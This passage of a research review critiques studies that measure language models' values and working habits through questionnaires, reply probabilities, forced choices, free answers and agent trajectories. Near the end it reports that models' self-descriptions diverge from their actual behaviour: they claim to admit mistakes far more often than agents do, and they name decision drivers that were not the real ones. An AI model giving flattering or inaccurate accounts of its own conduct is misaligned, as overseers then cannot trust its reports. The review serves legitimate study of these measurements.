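2. Within each query, average these sums over the replies tagged with a given value. Only positive correlations of at least 0.3 count as tags here.
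3. Average the results over all queries that have such a reply.
4. Repeat for each value and rank the values by their scores.

As a formula, with S_c for the queries that have a reply tagged with value c, and R_cs for the tagged replies to query s:

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_s (1/|R_cs|) Σ_r log P(r | s)

In Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, benevolence ranks first with a score of −161.8, and hedonism ranks last with −204.9. Averaging over all tagged replies at once, without step 2, gives similar rankings (a mean correlation of 0.92), but it changes one model's agreement with the PVQ-40 by 0.31.

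### How far the profiles agreed

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between profiles. The per-token column gives the correlations when step 1 uses the mean log-probability per token instead of the sum.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and replies | PVQ-40 and replies, per token | BFI-44 and BFI-10 | BFI-44 and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
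| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.36 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.08 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.27 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.58 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

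The two values questionnaires agreed with each other at a mean of 0.74, while the probability profile agreed with them at only 0.31 (PVQ-40) and 0.28 (PVQ-21). The two personality questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.77, while the probability profile agreed with them at 0.26 (BFI-44) and 0.11 (BFI-10). The gap was statistically significant for values and personality traits.

The results for individual models are much less certain. With only five traits, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and only a perfect correlation is significant in a two-sided test. The correlations of 0.90 for Qwen 3 235B and −0.50 for Qwen 3 30B may therefore not reflect a real difference between the models.

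The questionnaire figures also set a high benchmark. The BFI-10 is a short version of the BFI-44, and the PVQ-21 is derived from the PVQ-40, so correlating the scores within each pair is close to asking the same questions twice. Two independently written questionnaires would probably agree less.

Reply length strongly affects these scores. A 40-token reply with a mean log-probability of −4.5 per token scores −180. Ten more tokens at the same mean would lower the score to −225, a bigger difference than the whole range of Qwen 2.5 72B's value scores. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length lowered the mean agreement with the PVQ-40 from 0.31 to −0.04, and with the PVQ-21 from 0.28 to −0.16. Agreement with the BFI-44 fell to 0.17, while agreement with the BFI-10 rose slightly to 0.14.

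Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their conclusion is robust, since the questionnaires still agreed with each other far better than with the reply probabilities. They are right, but the same result means that the modest agreement on values may have come from reply length. In the summed scores, benevolence ranked first in seven of the eight models and second in the other. Every model scored the same replies, so if the replies tagged with benevolence were short, benevolence would have an advantage in all eight.

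Different values also get their scores from different queries, and dividing by length doesn't correct for this. Benevolence is scored on 11 queries, self-direction on 9 and power on 45. Some queries have more predictable answers than others, so a value can rank high because its replies answer the more predictable queries. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same query would remove this effect.

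### Items that give away what they measure

On questionnaires, a model usually gives similar answers to all the items about one value. This could mean that it has a stable disposition, but it could also mean that it recognises the items as related. Song and colleagues measured the consistency with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in item scores that the value labels explain:

η² = variation between values / total variation

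In the questionnaire scores, the labels explained, on average across models, 0.53 of the variation (η²) on the PVQ-40 and 0.49 on the BFI-44, compared with about 0.23 and 0.09 for random labels. In the reply probabilities, the labels explained no more than random ones would, with a typical η² of about 0.04 for values.

Song and colleagues infer that the stable dispositions suggested by questionnaires may not exist. But the same result also undermines the probability profile. If shuffled labels would organise the scores just as well, the order of the ten values in that profile is mostly noise, and we would expect a low correlation with the questionnaires even if the questionnaires were accurate. Splitting the queries in half and correlating the two resulting profiles would show how much of the order is noise.

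To show that the dataset wasn't at fault, the researchers analyzed the human ratings, using linked records for 559 participants who had given 24,320 ratings. They assigned tags to replies using some of the participants and tested the tags on the others. The match between a person's questionnaire profile and a reply's tags predicted how that person rated the reply, but only weakly. The partial correlation was 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits, so the match explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation.

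Value labels explained 8.4% of the variation between items in the held-out people's average ratings (η²), compared with 2.3% by chance. The same labels explained only a chance-level share of the variation in the models' probabilities, 2.2% with summed scores and 2.1% with per-token scores. Trait labels did not explain a significant share of the variation in the human ratings either.

So the value tags do contain some information, and length alone can't explain why the models' probabilities don't reflect it. However, the people rated replies they were shown, whereas the models assigned probabilities to the replies' exact wording. A closer comparison would have the models rate the replies too. Han and colleagues had 44 models, including some of the same Gemma 3 models, rate the same replies. Most favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement, which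 is the kind of prosocial profile that questionnaires produce.

Song and colleagues attribute the difference to transparency, meaning that it is easy to tell what a questionnaire item measures. For example, an item about having a "forgiving nature" clearly concerns agreeableness. They showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true matches found, and has a maximum of 1. Mean scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across the four questionnaires, compared with 0.09 on the Value Portrait items.

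Part of that gap probably comes from the tags. Under these tags, a model is marked wrong if it denies that the reply about love measures power, though most readers would agree with the model. The prompt for the Value Portrait items was also stricter, because it asked whether the item *primarily* measured the value.

The better evidence for transparency is an experiment in which researchers rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make their purpose less obvious. "Tends to be lazy", for example, became "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear". The models classified the rewritten items less well, though F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40 and from 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI-44.

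On the BFI-44, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but in only five of the eight models, and the drop was not significant at the 5% level. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits.

Wording clearly affects how consistent the personality answers are, but it's less clear that the original consistency was an illusion. "Tends to be lazy" sums up many habits and the laundry item describes only one of them, so people who are lazy in general may still do their laundry on time. Human answers might therefore become less consistent after the rewriting too, but the experiment compared only models. People can also see that an item about forgiveness is about being nice, and psychologists don't dismiss their answers for that reason alone. A language model doesn't do laundry,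 so its answer to the new item may be closer to a guess.

A comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives the transparency account some further support. Instruction tuning raised η² from 0.42 to 0.61 on average on the original PVQ-40 items, but barely changed it on the rewritten items (0.453 to 0.447). All four pairs showed a larger increase on the original items, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance, and the BFI-44 did not show this pattern.

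Instruction tuning also raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 cases. Reply scores for the same traits rose in seven cases and fell in five. Across all ten values, reply scores changed in similar ways across models, so the changes weren't random, but they had no consistent relationship to the changes in questionnaire scores. Since the replies were the same each time, the similarity could also have come from a shift in which styles instruction-tuned models assign higher probability.

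### Personas

Song and colleagues next gave seven of the models system prompts such as "You are a male" or "You are 80 years old or older", with an instruction to think, behave and talk accordingly. For each persona, they computed how far each of the ten values shifted from the model's profile without a persona. They compared the ten shifts with how the same group differs from the average in the European Social Survey, using data from 37,398 respondents.

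The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
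| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The questionnaire scores mostly shifted in the same direction as the human differences. On the PVQ-40, 62 of the 80 shifts matched in sign, compared with 40 for the reply probabilities, which is the number expected by chance. But the questionnaire shifts overstated how much these groups differ. Relative to the spread of each profile, they were more than three times the size of the human differences.

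Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can simulate a demographic group, because the items make it easy to work out what an 80-year-old is supposed to say about tradition. The reply-probability results suggest an additional explanation. Men and women make up the whole survey sample, so their differences from the average are exact opposites. If every persona prompt moved the reply probabilities in roughly the same direction, the similarity would be negative for one sex and about equally positive for the other.

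That is what happened, with −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. The political and educational pairs show the same pattern. The shifts may therefore come mostly from adding a system prompt that tells the model to play a role, since the baseline had no such prompt. Subtracting the female profile from the male one would remove this common shift and show whether any human-like difference remains. Until someone does this, a mean similarity of −0.03 is weak evidence that personas don't produce human-like differences in everyday replies.

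### Whether a reply's probability is behaviour

The argument for using probabilities comes from research on grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking the model about language. For example, a researcher can check whether "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

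In tests on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, measuring probabilities directly was usually at least as accurate as asking the models questions. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its answers correlated with the direct measurement. A model can thus assign sensible probabilities and still answer questions about them inaccurately. Similarly, a questionnaire might fail because it relies on a model's description of its own tendencies, which the probabilities measure directly.

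Song and colleagues make this argument and also cite *Log probabilities are a reliable estimate of semantic plausibility* (Kauf and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that probabilities depend less on the prompt's format.

The analogy has limits. Hu and Levy could see which method did better because grammar questions have correct answers, but there are no known correct answers about a model's values. They also compared the probabilities of pairs that differed in only one word or grammatical feature, so length, topic and style stayed nearly constant, whereas the Value Portrait replies differ in all three. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's string probabilities as its underlying competence and its replies to prompts as its behaviour, so on their terms the questionnaire answers would be the behaviour.

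Models sample their replies from these probabilities, which is still a good reason to connect the probabilities with behaviour. But the probabilities of the five prewritten replies may not indicate much about the replies that users receive. Song and colleagues checked this by sampling ten replies per query from each model at temperature 1 and ranking them together with the prewritten ones by log-probability. The most probable prewritten reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 and a mean rank of 5.7. If the prewritten replies were no different from the model's own, its median rank would be 2.

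The overall median combines two very different groups of models. The median rank was 1 in Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 30B and both GPT-OSS models, and between 9 and 11 in the other four. Both Gemma models had a median of 11, the worst possible rank, so for at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the prewritten ones.

Even a rank of 1 doesn't show that a reply is typical of the model. The ranking used summed log-probabilities, which fall as a reply gets longer, and the prompt didn't limit the sampled replies to 50 words. A fluent 300-token reply with a mean log-probability of −0.8 per token scores −240. A prewritten 40-token reply with a mean of −4.5 scores −180 and ranks above it, even though the model would be very unlikely to write like that. Song and colleagues suggest instead that these models' samples were more diffuse, and acknowledge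 that the ranks don't show how often the prewritten replies would occur in practice.

That frequency would be close to zero for any exact text of this length. A log-probability of −162, the benevolence average for Qwen 2.5 72B, corresponds to about one chance in 10⁷⁰. What users experience is the rate at which a model expresses a value in any wording, which is a sum over all the replies that express it:

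P(value c | query) = Σ P(y | query), over every reply y that expresses c

Five prewritten replies are a tiny sample of the terms in this sum. Holtzman and colleagues described how different wordings of a short answer compete for probability, and this competition is far more severe for advice that a model could phrase in millions of ways.

Averaging logarithms makes the mismatch worse, because the average depends heavily on the least likely replies, while the rate depends almost entirely on the most likely ones. Suppose two replies tagged with benevolence have log-probabilities of −100 and −260, and two tagged with power both have −175. Power gets the higher score, −175 against −180, but the model is about 10³² times more likely to produce one of the benevolence replies than one of the power replies.

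Song and colleagues describe their score as between a questionnaire and free generation, and they recommend analysing open-ended replies as well. A later benchmark reuses some Value Portrait items with other ways of answering. For now, the low agreement in this study is good evidence that a questionnaire profile doesn't predict the probabilities a model assigns to replies written by someone else, but much weaker evidence about the advice the model would give in its own words.

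## The same situations rated, chosen between and answered freely

Questionnaires and requests for advice differ in content as well as format, so either could cause a mismatch between a model's answers to them. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the content fixed by giving each model the same 5,144 situations in several formats. Of these, 104 come from Value Portrait, each with its five prewritten replies. The rest are dilemmas with two possible actions: 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas (conflicts over how AI systems should act), 1,360 from DailyDilemmas (everyday life) and 680 from MoralChoice (short moral choices).

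Each model responded in three formats:

- **Rating:** The model saw one option on its own and said how similar it was to its own thoughts, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choice:** The model saw two options and picked one. It saw every pair in both orders.
- **Free answer:** The model saw no options and wrote briefly what should be done and why.

The researchers tested 35 configurations (open-weight models with fixed settings), of which 20 were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models. Each gave one reply per prompt at temperature 0, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between formats.

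### One situation in three formats

The paper reports how GLM-4.7-Flash responded to a Value Portrait query about a troubled marriage. When the model rated the five replies separately, it gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to reply 3, which recommends personal growth and a support network. When it chose between pairs of replies, it preferred reply 1 to each of the other four, including reply 3, whichever was shown first. When it answered freely, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to "regain control".

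Chetvergov and colleagues use this case to argue against averaging the three results into one profile. But only the rating and the choice conflict, since the model rated reply 3 above reply 1 and then preferred reply 1. The free answer fits both, because someone can hire a lawyer and build a support network. GLM-4.7-Flash is also an awkward example, as only 53% of its choices were in a valid format.

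### How often choices followed ratings

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of options a score s. It is 1 if the model chose the option it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the one it had rated lower, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged s within each of the four collections, subtracted 0.5 for chance, and averaged the results:

effect = ¼ Σ_b (mean of s in collection b − 0.5)

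The effect is 0 if choices follow ratings no more often than chance and 0.5 if they always do. Weighting the collections equally keeps the 3,000 AI dilemmas from outweighing the 104 Value Portrait situations.

Chetvergov and colleagues could calculate this effect for 17 configurations, and it was positive for all 17 in every collection. They counted it as supported only if it also met these conditions:

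- At least 80% of the responses in every collection were valid, covering at least 80 situations.
- The effect was significant after correction for multiple testing.
- It was positive in at least three collections and did not turn negative when any one collection was left out.

Ten configurations passed, all instruction-tuned. Their median effect was 0.228, which means choices matched ratings about 73% of the time, with ties counting as half. Qwen3.6 27B had the highest match rate, 86%.

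Ratings also predicted choices in the seven models left out of the "ten of 17". Their effects were significant and positive in every collection, so they can only have failed the rule on valid responses. The count therefore mostly reflects how reliably models followed the reply format.

The 73% figure may also understate consistency, because a six-point scale produces ties. If 30% of pairs were tied, a score of 73% would mean that choices followed ratings in 83% of the remaining pairs. Ties may also explain why the median effect was only 0.120 on Value Portrait, compared with at least 0.222 on the other collections. Five pieces of advice on one problem are probably harder to rate differently than two opposing actions.

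### Why missing data is not zero agreement

The other 18 configurations, 14 base models and four instruction-tuned ones, gave too few valid replies for any estimate. Among the instruction-tuned ones, Ministral 3 14B gave valid ratings for every option but no valid choices, while Mistral Nemo always gave valid choices but gave valid ratings only 4.6% of the time.

These models may or may not have consistent values. Entering their missing results as zeros would cut the mean effect from 0.207 across 17 configurations to 0.101 across 35, and make the median zero. A reader would conclude that ratings are typically unrelated to choices, even though the zeros stand for replies in the wrong format.

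The same problem can distort comparisons before and after fine-tuning. In all 13 families with both a base and an instruction-tuned version, the tuned version gave a larger share of valid replies, by a median of 35 percentage points. Its profile would therefore rest on more situations than the base model's, and could differ for that reason alone. Chetvergov and colleagues sensibly don't claim that instruction tuning changed the models' values.

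### Option order and a model's own answers

The order of the options significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough valid data. Ten leaned towards option A and eight towards B, so the median shift was only 2.2 percentage points towards A. Ignoring direction, the median distance from an even split was about 7.5 points.

A shift in the share of A choices also understates how many choices depend on order. A model that always picks the same option regardless of position chooses A exactly half the time, so any excess must come from pairs where it picked A in both orders:

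share of A − 0.5 = ½ (pairs with A chosen twice − pairs with B chosen twice)

Ministral 8B chose A 65.7% of the time, so order must have determined its choice in at least 31% of pairs. The true share could be higher, since pairs where it chose B twice cancel out pairs where it chose A twice.

Not every study finds large order effects. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten options in balanced orders and describes position bias as negligible, although the first position received up to 15.6% of the choices for some groups of options, rather than the expected 10%. The analysis also pooled the models, which would hide opposite leanings like those in *STONIC*. Presenting pairs in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also does, balances out this bias but doesn't create a preference where the model has none.

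Finally, the researchers had each model choose between its own free answer and prewritten options, showing each pair in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prewritten option both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. In all 17 configurations with enough data, the model preferred its own answers, with a median score of 0.79. If the order had never changed a choice, that score would mean the model chose its own answer about 90% of the time.

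This suggests strong continuity between what models write and what they choose, but models may instead prefer fuller answers. The free answer explained what to do and why, while many of the prewritten options only named an action. Offering each model a free answer written by a different model would help to separate the two explanations.

### Value profiles across formats

To compare values as well as choices, Chetvergov and colleagues used a program to score each option and each free answer on Schwartz's ten values. For each model, they then built a value profile for each format and correlated the rankings between formats.

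| Formats compared | Models | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.733 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.436 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.503 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| PVQ-40 questionnaire and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The high correlation between ratings and choices comes partly from the method, because both profiles use the same scores for the same prewritten options and so share any errors in those scores. Even if the program assigned values to options at random, a model that chose what it rated highly would get two similar profiles. Free answers are new text with new scoring errors, and these errors would lower their correlations with the other formats even if the model's priorities stayed the same.

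The profiles also measure slightly different things. Ratings and choices show which values a model favours among the given options, while free answers show which values its text supports. Achievement ranked tenth in ratings and ninth in choices but fourth in free answers. This could be because models mention competence and success in most of their advice without preferring the option that stresses them most.

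A stricter test measured how much more alike two profiles were when they came from the same situation than when they came from two random situations in the same collection. For ratings and free answers, this difference in cosine similarity was positive in all 18 configurations, but its median was only 0.07. No configuration met the 80% rule in all four collections, mainly because the scoring program often found no values in the text.

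### How the scorer changes the profile

The main scorer uses one program to extract statements that express a value and another, ValueLlama, to judge whether each statement supports or opposes each value. The researchers compared this scorer with four alternatives. Three used DeBERTa, a text classifier that detects whether a value is present without judging whether the text supports it. The fourth used FULCRA, which predicts scores for all ten values from the whole answer.

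The last column compares three of the scorers with human annotators, who labelled the values in 200 answers. It gives the probability that a scorer ranks a value the annotators found in an answer higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Scorer | Answers with any value found | Highest-ranked values | Lowest-ranked values | Match with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | 53.1% | Benevolence, security, conformity | Universalism, power | 0.585 |
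| DeBERTa, extracted statements | 96.3% | Universalism, security, conformity | Power, achievement | 0.784 |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | Security, conformity, benevolence | Achievement, tradition | – |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | Security, conformity, benevolence | Tradition, achievement | – |
| FULCRA, whole answer | 97.1% | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Stimulation, tradition | 0.893 (91 answers) |

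Universalism ranks ninth with ValueLlama and first with DeBERTa, even though both scored the same extracted statements. The models therefore appear to care either little or a lot about people in general and nature, depending on the scorer. Security ranks in the top three with every scorer, so that finding is more trustworthy.

ValueLlama ranked universalism low mostly because it failed to detect the value. It detected universalism in only 4.5% of answers, and those answers almost always supported it. The researchers also examined eight answers in which ValueLlama detected no value and DeBERTa detected a strong one. All eight explicitly stated a value, so a zero from ValueLlama doesn't mean the text is neutral.

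The free-answer correlations are therefore weaker evidence, because they rely on ValueLlama, the scorer that agreed least with the annotators. The comparison is a little unfair to ValueLlama, which is designed to judge whether an answer supports or opposes a value, not just whether the value is present. FULCRA agreed most with the annotators, but it found several values in nearly every answer and scored the top two almost equally, so it is a poor guide to which value comes first.

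Human judgement is also an uncertain standard here, since the annotators' chance-corrected agreement on whether a value was present was only 0.415. Two annotators in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reached 0.75 on a similar task, so clearer texts or instructions may help. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people picking the main value in a short text agreed 62.4% of the time. ValueLlama and sentence-level DeBERTa agreed on the top value in 31.3% of *STONIC*'s free answers. The texts differ, but the gap suggests that scorers disagree partly for reasons other than ambiguous writing.

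### When models may decline to choose

*STONIC* used only forced choices, so even a model with no preference had to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of this by comparing two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in 24 models. This paper is unrelated to the one of the same name about spaces before answer letters.

For the stated ranking, the researchers asked the models which of two values should generally take priority. For the revealed ranking, they had the models choose between actions in the 3,000 AIRiskDilemmas. Each chosen action counted as a win for the values behind it, and the researchers converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. In some versions, the models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended, and the researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

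When the stated questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation between the rankings they produced varied widely across models. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated questions raised it considerably, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to near zero or below for many models.

The rise makes sense if forced answers to close comparisons are mostly noise. Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the stated questions, so forcing a choice had affected a large part of every ranking. But leaving out neutral answers can bias a ranking based on win rates. If a model makes firm choices about privacy only when the alternative is creativity or adaptability, privacy can win every comparison that counts towards the ranking, even though none of them is with truthfulness.

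A simpler explanation for the collapse is that very little data remained. The researchers excluded only models with more than 99% neutral answers, so a model could be included with only 30 decisions from the 3,000 dilemmas to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero then shows that the forced ranking contained many decisions the model would have declined to make, not that the model acts against its stated values. Unreadable replies in *STONIC* don't show such a conflict either.

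Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and instructed it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, including in the Claude models. The stated rankings may have had little to do with how the models make decisions. But a model that considers how much is at stake would also have good reason to depart from its ranking, because always favouring the higher-ranked value could mean preventing a trivial breach of privacy rather than a serious injury.

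### Short choices and long arguments

The length of an answer can also change the value profile. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short format, the models chose between two actions in each of the 1,360 dilemmas in the DailyDilemmas dataset, which lists the values behind each action from a set of 301. Nair and Wang estimated the strength of each value with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from the results of team games.

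In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of their own value preferences. GPT-4o then assigned values to each argument. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared:

preference for v = − average of (position of the first argument expressing v / number of arguments)

The short and long profiles correlated only weakly. Instruction-tuned versions were somewhat more consistent than base models. The long profiles also differed from one another, the five-argument version most of all, so the difference between choosing and writing doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

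Some of it is probably noise. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per question and found that even these didn't fully agree on the order of values. If two measures reflect the same priorities, the correlation we should expect between them is at most

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is how well a measure correlates with a repeat of itself. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the ceiling would be 0.6. OLMo 7B was among the least consistent models across repeated long answers and also had a weak correlation between short and long ones, as this account would predict.

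The scoring method may add to the mismatch. A value that comes up in many arguments has more chances to appear early, so it can seem to be a higher priority than it is. The short format also uses the dataset's value labels, while the long format relies on GPT-4o to identify values in new text, which raises the scorer problem again.

### Priorities a model follows but does not report

A model could have consistent priorities without describing them accurately. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with choices between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. The researchers used four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with two reasoning settings, and estimated how much weight each one gave to each attribute f:

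log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ_f β_f × (level of f in A − level of f in B)

These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, about 11 percentage points more than weighting all attributes equally did. The models' priorities were therefore fairly stable, at least within one type of decision.

The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Their answer matched the attribute with the largest estimated effect 61.0% of the time, and asking them to score each attribute separately did no better, at 61.3%. These results are less impressive than a comparison with one-in-four guessing suggests, because a model could be right about half the time or more by naming any attribute that favours the option it chose. That option is often better on only one or two attributes, if the researchers drew the levels independently and evenly.

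When the estimated weights and the models' reports disagreed, the weights could have been wrong instead of the reports. To check, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt in 314 of these cases. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated effect changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So the weights were usually a better indicator than the reports of what had driven the decision.

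Disagreement was also much more common in close decisions. The model named a different attribute from the one estimated to have the largest effect 42.0% of the time when the top two attributes had similar effects, and 11.0% of the time when one clearly dominated.

### No single set of priorities, or different considerations?

These results could mean that models have no single set of value priorities and that each format produces its own. They could also mean that different tasks properly call for different considerations. For example, someone who ranks universal fairness first in a questionnaire isn't being inconsistent if they advise a frightened friend to think about safety.

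The second reading fits what happens when the task itself changes. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with responses to concrete conflicts in ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Benevolence and tradition rose in relative priority in all ten models, while power and conformity fell in nine. Models with no real priorities would be unlikely to shift together, although the shared scenarios and single GPT-4o judge could also have pushed them the same way. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found that giving both people and models four options instead of two changed which values their choices expressed.

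However, this reading can't justify a model changing its choice when the options swap places, because position is not a moral consideration. It is also a weak explanation when a model rates one reply above another and then chooses the lower-rated one, because the situation and the replies are the same. On those pairs, the model either has no settled preference or has one that the format overrides.

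*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 models 150,000 survey queries each and argues that their answers vary around a stable core of values. But a model can be stable across survey questions and still show a different profile of values in free text.

The most plausible position is in between. Models seem to have priorities that hold across formats when one option is clearly better by their own standards, but no firm preference when the options are close. This would explain why choices usually follow ratings but also depend on order, why so many answers become neutral when the prompt allows it, and why stated reasons are least accurate in close decisions. *STONIC*'s data could test this explanation. If it is right, choices should follow ratings far more often when two options are three points apart on the scale than when they are one point apart, and reversing the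 order should rarely change the choice for pairs three points apart.

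## Agents on everyday tasks: probabilities, self-reports and observed habits

The comparisons so far have covered only text, such as a rating, a choice or a piece of advice. In *AgentHabit*, Song and colleagues watched models carry out tasks, then compared the models' actions with their self-reports and, for four models, with log-probabilities.

The study measures working habits rather than moral values. Whether an agent asks questions before answering, or how often it searches the web, reveals little about what it considers important. A few habits do involve honesty, such as whether the agent admits that it can't meet all of a user's requirements. Habits are still a useful test case because an observer can check them more easily than values such as benevolence or universalism.

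### Finding and labelling the habits

To find the habits, three of the researchers and three language models separately read 408 trajectories (eight models, each doing 17 tasks three times) and noted how the agents differed. Merging and pruning their 716 proposals left 23 behavioural axes, which cover how an agent deals with the user, gathers information, justifies its decisions, plans and checks its work, and presents the result. Each axis has three to five labels, a rule about which evidence counts, and an extra label for trajectories where the axis doesn't apply.

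On 17 new tasks, a simple classifier using these labels could tell which of two models had produced which trajectory 92.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% using ratings on Schwartz's ten values. But single runs varied a lot, so these habits are tendencies that only show up over many runs. When a model repeated a task, two of its runs had the same label on an axis 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for runs by different models.

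For the main benchmark, the researchers prepared 86 new tasks on topics such as travel planning, personal finance and legal documents. The agents could search the web, run Python code, ask the user questions and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, working from a private sheet of facts. It volunteered some facts, gave others only if the agent asked about that topic, and never revealed a few. When the agent submitted an answer, the simulated user could accept it, request changes (at most twice) or give up. The requests for changes matter because some habits, such as how an agent admits a mistake, appear only after a complaint.

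Each of 18 models did every task three times, which gave 4,644 trajectories, and the judge model labelled each trajectory three times. The judge agreed with the human majority on 83.5% of test cases, excluding 27 of the 391 cases in which all three annotators chose different labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 62.6% of labels on average, while the judge agreed with individual annotators on 65% to 82%. The judge's labels are therefore about as reliable as one person's, but people often disagree about these labels.

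### Two ways to ask about a habit

For the self-reports, 14 of the models answered one multiple-choice question per axis, ten times each, with the options shuffled. The models were instructed to report what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant would do.

The log-probability probe used the same questions but listed no options. The researchers treated the full description of each possible behaviour as the model's reply and computed its mean log-probability per token. They then turned the scores on each axis into a distribution. One question, for example, is how the assistant responds when it can't satisfy all the user's constraints. The probe scored four possible replies, including one that describes explaining the conflict and offering an alternative. The researchers ran the probe on GPT-OSS 120B and three sizes of Gemma 4.

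The probe measures how a model answers a question about itself, not what the agent does on a task, so it is closer to a self-report than to behaviour. To measure the probability of the habit itself, a researcher could pause a trajectory before the agent's first action and read the probability that it calls the tool for asking the user questions.

For the four probed models, the three measures compared as follows:

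| Measures compared | Mode agreement | Distributional similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and behaviour | 28.3% | 0.492 |
| Probe and self-report | 33.7% | 0.374 |
| Self-report and behaviour | 45.7% | 0.434 |

Across 23 axes and four models, the probe's top answer matched the most common behaviour in 26 of 92 cases. Random guessing would match in about 23, or 25%. Song and colleagues give a higher chance level for mode agreement, 33.3%, because they assume ten random answers per question and count ties as matches, whereas the probe has only one top answer per axis.

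Self-reports did better, with mode agreement with behaviour averaging 50.9% across all 14 models, from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But this is weak evidence that self-reports capture a model's own habits, because agreement was almost as high, at 48.7%, when the researchers compared each model's self-report with the behaviour of the other 13 models. Most of what the self-reports got right was therefore true of these agents in general. Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception. Its self-report matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of axes and that of other models on 31.8%.

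Some of the errors made the model look better than it was, and others made it look worse. In 96.4% of answers, the model said that it explicitly admits its mistakes when revising work after criticism, but agents did so in only 22.9% of cases. In 67.9% of answers, it said that it applies the user's requirements inconsistently across successive outputs, but agents did so in 27.4% of cases.

The questionnaire also didn't specify which tools the models would have. In 77.9% of answers, the model said it does no web searches, while agents with a search tool did none in 47.7% of cases. Reporting no searches is reasonable for a model that assumes it can't search.

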